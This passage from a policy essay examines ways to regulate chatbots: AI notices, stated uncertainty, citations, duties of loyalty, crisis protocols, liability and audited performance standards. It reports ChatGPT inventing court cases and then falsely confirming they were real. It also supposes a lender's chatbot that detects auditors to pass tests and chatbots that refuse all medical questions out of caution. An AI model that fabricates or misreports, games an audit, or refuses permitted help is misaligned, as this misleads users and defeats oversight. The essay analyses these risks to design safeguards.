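In the earlier example, a notice made users warier of all 100 pieces of advice, so they followed six fewer bad pieces but also 24 fewer sound ones. Suppose instead that checkable sources cut the sound advice users follow from 72 pieces to 68, and the bad advice from 18 to 10. Users would then follow eight fewer bad pieces and only four fewer sound ones. That would be worthwhile if a bad piece did more than half as much harm as a sound one did good. For the notice to be worthwhile, a bad piece would have to do more than four times as much harm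 as a sound one did good.

An AI that says it is unsure can make users less likely to follow its wrong answers. In 2024 Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers opened with words such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right, apparently because they followed fewer wrong answers. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that wasn't statistically significant. A rule that made chatbots sound less human could therefore remove the more useful first-person wording.

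Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people who read language models' ordinary explanations overestimated how often the models were right. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, people judged its accuracy better. This works only if the model's confidence is a good guide to whether it is right. Otherwise, a company could protect itself by hedging every answer, and users would learn to ignore the hedges as they ignore banners. A regulator can test this by collecting the answers a chatbot marks as 70% certain and seeing whether about 70% of them are right.

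Sources help when people use them. In a 2025 experiment with 308 people, Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on an AI's answers, right or wrong, but that people relied less on the wrong answers when they also came with sources.

Citations can also do harm. Yifan Ding and colleagues (2025) showed people a commercial chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. Trust was lower among people who checked them. A citation can therefore lend authority to a weak claim unless the reader checks the source.

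Chatbots may give users few sources to check in ordinary conversations. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 489,283 chatbot answers, each with the user's next message. Among answers that made a checkable claim, 31.9% appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. Correcting for false positives in the software that detected these appeals would lower the 31.9% to about 21%, and the records may be missing some links that users saw on screen. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that chatbots often appeal to authority without showing a source.

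Users asked for evidence or disputed the answer in 28.7% of these exchanges. Both reactions were more likely when the answer suggested checking or expressed uncertainty, though the link with uncertainty was slight. The wording may not have caused the extra scrutiny, because a doubtful question might produce both a hedged answer and a sceptical user. Biswas and Lin also couldn't see whether people looked anything up elsewhere.

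Asking a chatbot whether its answer is right is a poor substitute for checking another source. In the American lawsuit *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawyer asked ChatGPT whether the court cases it had supplied were real. It said they were, and he filed them. The court fined him and his colleague after it emerged that ChatGPT had invented the cases. The lawyer already knew he was using ChatGPT, so a link to a court database would have helped him more than a reminder that it was an AI.

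Making people think before they see an AI's advice can reduce their reliance on bad advice, but people dislike it. In a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, some participants had to make their own decision before seeing the AI's recommendation, or had to wait for it. These participants followed fewer wrong recommendations than people who got the recommendation with an explanation. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped them most, so companies are unlikely to adopt such designs voluntarily.

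Users who want quick answers may not make the extra effort, so a chatbot could ask for it only where a mistake could cause serious harm. A pharmacy's chatbot could answer questions about opening hours immediately, but ask users what other medicines they take before it discusses ibuprofen, and link to the relevant warning in the official leaflet. All these experiments were short, though, and none shows whether people would still follow the link after a month.

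### Duties on the provider

The woman asking about ibuprofen would be safer if the pharmacy owed her a duty of loyalty, which would require it to make its chatbot act in her interest. Doctors and lawyers already owe such a duty, and the law professor Jack Balkin has argued since the mid-2010s that online companies holding people's personal data should owe something similar. The pharmacy could still sell painkillers through its chatbot, but it couldn't set the chatbot up to recommend its own brand to someone who should see a doctor. Unlike a purpose disclosure, this duty would protect customers who never read or check anything.

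The best evidence comes from financial advice. Vivek Bhattacharya, Gastón Illanes and Manisha Padi compared sales of annuities, a retirement product, in American counties on either side of state borders, where brokers in only one state had a legal duty of loyalty to their clients. The duty seems to have raised the risk-adjusted returns on what clients bought by about a quarter of a percentage point. This is encouraging, given that disclosing a conflict of interest made advisers in the coin experiment exaggerate more.

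Lina Khan and David Pozen objected to Balkin's proposal in 2019. They argued that a company whose profits depend on keeping people online can't be loyal to both its users and its shareholders, and that a vague duty might replace stronger rules. The objection is strongest for a companion app that earns more the longer people chat. It is weaker against specific duties that a court can apply, such as a ban on recommending a product because its seller pays the provider more.

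The state companion laws impose a narrower duty to have crisis protocols. According to LexBlog, Washington requires operators to use reasonable methods to detect signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, including eating disorders, to refer users to a crisis line, and to take measures to prevent content that encourages self-harm or describes how to do it. Tobey and colleagues report that Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require operators to escalate their response to repeated or severe warning signs. In Oregon, operators must use clinical best practice to guide their response if a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after seeing the crisis resources.

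Oregon's extra step matters because a phone number alone may not be enough. In a 2019 trial on an online peer-support service, Adam Jaroszewski, Robert Morris and Matthew Nock randomly assigned users whom software had flagged as being in crisis to get the usual referral, either alone or with a short exercise about their reasons for not seeking help. Those who got the exercise were 23% more likely to report using a crisis service. The trial didn't involve a companion chatbot or show that the exercise prevented suicides. It also doesn't show whether automatic referrals put people off when software mistakes a sad joke for an emergency. But it shows that researchers can test and improve a specific crisis protocol, which they can't do with a rule that only requires having one.

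Liability applies after harm has happened, but it gives companies a reason to prevent it. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay him about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. His claim didn't depend on whether he thought he was dealing with a person.

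Levy reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had harmed children and deceived adults in breach of consumer-protection law. In the European Union, a revised directive makes producers liable for defective software sold from 9 December 2026, and covers medically recognised psychological harm. But the directive doesn't treat information as a product, so courts may have to decide whether a wrong answer about ibuprofen is a defect in the software or just information.

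Under a liability rule, an injured user often can't prove that the advice caused the injury, or may never find out that it was wrong. Liability may also make companies so cautious that their chatbots refuse to discuss medicine at all, which could leave people worse off, as the antidepressant warnings may have done. A negligence rule limits that danger because a company is liable only if it failed to take reasonable care, not whenever an answer is wrong. It still does little for people who suffer small losses they never notice.

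### Performance standards

The rules so far prescribe something about the chatbot or its provider, and a determined company can often comply without helping anyone. In *Performance-Based Consumer Law* (2015), the American law professor Lauren Willis proposed setting a result and letting the company choose how to reach it. The company would have to show, by testing its real customers, that enough of them understand the important facts about what they have bought, or that their purchases suit their circumstances.

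Willis had studied how companies get round weaker rules. From 2010, American banks needed customers' consent before charging overdraft fees on everyday debit-card purchases. Banks marketed overdraft coverage hard, and customers who often overdrew, whom the rule had most reason to protect, were especially likely to consent. Companies are already good at testing wording to increase sales, and a performance standard would make it profitable for them to test whether their wording informs customers.

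Consider a lender whose chatbot sells 5,000 one-year loans of £1,000 every three months, at a cost to each borrower of £240. The regulator could set this standard:

- **Target:** two days after signing, at least 80% of borrowers can state the total they must repay to within £50, and know what happens if they miss a payment.
- **Test:** an independent auditor picks 400 borrowers at random each quarter and asks them, without letting the lender choose the questions.
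- **Consequence:** if the lender fails, every borrower from that quarter can repay the £1,000 without interest or fees, and the chatbot stops selling until it passes a new test.

If the true rate were exactly 80%, the auditor would expect 320 correct answers, but chance could produce a few more or fewer. With a pass mark of 307, a lender that just met the target would fail about 5% of the time, while one whose true rate was 70% would almost always fail. Up to £1.2 million would depend on the result. The lender might keep its AI notice, but it would probably improve its result more by having borrowers type in the total before they sign, or by replacing several charges with one.

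A customer can understand a loan and still be unable to afford it. The auditor could therefore run a second test, with 200 simulated customers whose stated income doesn't cover the repayments, and require the chatbot to turn away or redirect at least 190 of them. This would catch a chatbot that explains a loan accurately but still sells it to people who can't afford the repayments. It would also be cheaper than sending mystery shoppers to a branch, because software can play the customers.

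Companies could game such tests. A lender might coach borrowers on the expected questions, turn down people who are bad at arithmetic, or build a chatbot that detects auditors, as Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests. Auditors can change the questions, watch whom the lender refuses, and compare the tests with records of real conversations. Coaching would also do some good if it helped a borrower remember that she owes £1,240. Borrowers who don't answer the auditor's call would be a harder problem, since they may understand less than those who do. Small companies might also struggle to pay for the audits, so a regulator could start with the largest lenders.

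Some existing rules provide part of this protection. Since 2023, Britain's financial regulator has required firms to monitor whether customers get good outcomes and, where appropriate, to test whether customers understand what they are sent. According to Tobey and colleagues, Connecticut's law on AI companions forbids providers from offering minors a chatbot if its capacity for certain harmful interactions is reasonably foreseeable, whatever precautions the provider took.

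California's new child-safety law for companion chatbots uses similar methods but has a different target. LaCasse reports that it combines safety assessments, testing, independent audits and parental controls with limits on emotional manipulation. Ashurst Perkins Coie's *Chatbot rules continue to evolve in California and Colorado* adds that it requires a published child-safety policy and default settings that only a parent can change. The version of the bill that CalMatters summarised requires operators to assess the risks before they release a new or substantially changed chatbot, and to report any evaluation results for each type of harm. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* notes that the audit reports stay confidential.

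The law doesn't seem to set a maximum rate of failure, so an operator could apparently pass such an audit by documenting the risks properly, even if many children still came to harm. Because the reports are confidential, parents also can't use them to choose a safer chatbot, the way diners used hygiene grades to choose cleaner restaurants. The audits could still give regulators the measurements they would need to set a target later.

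Nobody has run a trial of performance standards for chatbots, so the case for them relies on reasoning and analogy. The closest analogy is the CARD Act, where limits on fees saved cardholders far more money than a notice about repayment did. But those limits directly restricted what banks could charge, whereas the protection from a performance standard depends on how well its test measures performance.

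### Where a notice remains the right tool

A notice is still the best first step wherever people reasonably expect a human, if only because it ends the deception. These situations include phone calls from a business, replies from a clinic, messages of sympathy and any chat in which a bot takes over from a staff member. Calls need a spoken notice at the start and a way to reach a person.

A notice also makes other rules easier to enforce, because a chatbot that says it is human contradicts the notice. Washington's law relies on that contradiction. On a chatbot's own website, a notice has little effect, but it also has almost no downside as long as nobody treats it as a defence to other legal claims.

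The table shows which measures act most directly on each harm. Each rating is a judgement of how well the evidence supports the measure, not of how serious the harm is.

| Harm | Measures that act on it | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Deception about what the user is talking to | A notice where people expect a human; truthful answers when asked; a ban on claiming to be human | Strong that people can be fooled and that a clear notice corrects them; moderate that models can answer truthfully; no trial of a ban |
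| Manipulation | Purpose disclosure; a duty of loyalty; limits on flattery and emotional pressure | Moderate for purpose disclosure, from several experiments; indirect for loyalty, from financial advice; moderate that the restricted tactics affect adults, but untested as a legal rule |
| Misplaced reliance | Accurate statements of uncertainty; sources that users can check; prompts to think first; liability; performance standards | Moderate for the first three, from short experiments, with a known risk that unchecked citations backfire; weak for liability; performance standards untested for chatbots |
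| Dependence | Limits on simulated relationships; suggestions to take a break; crisis protocols for users in danger | Weak for the first two, with no trial of New York's limits; limited for crisis protocols, from a trial on a different kind of service |
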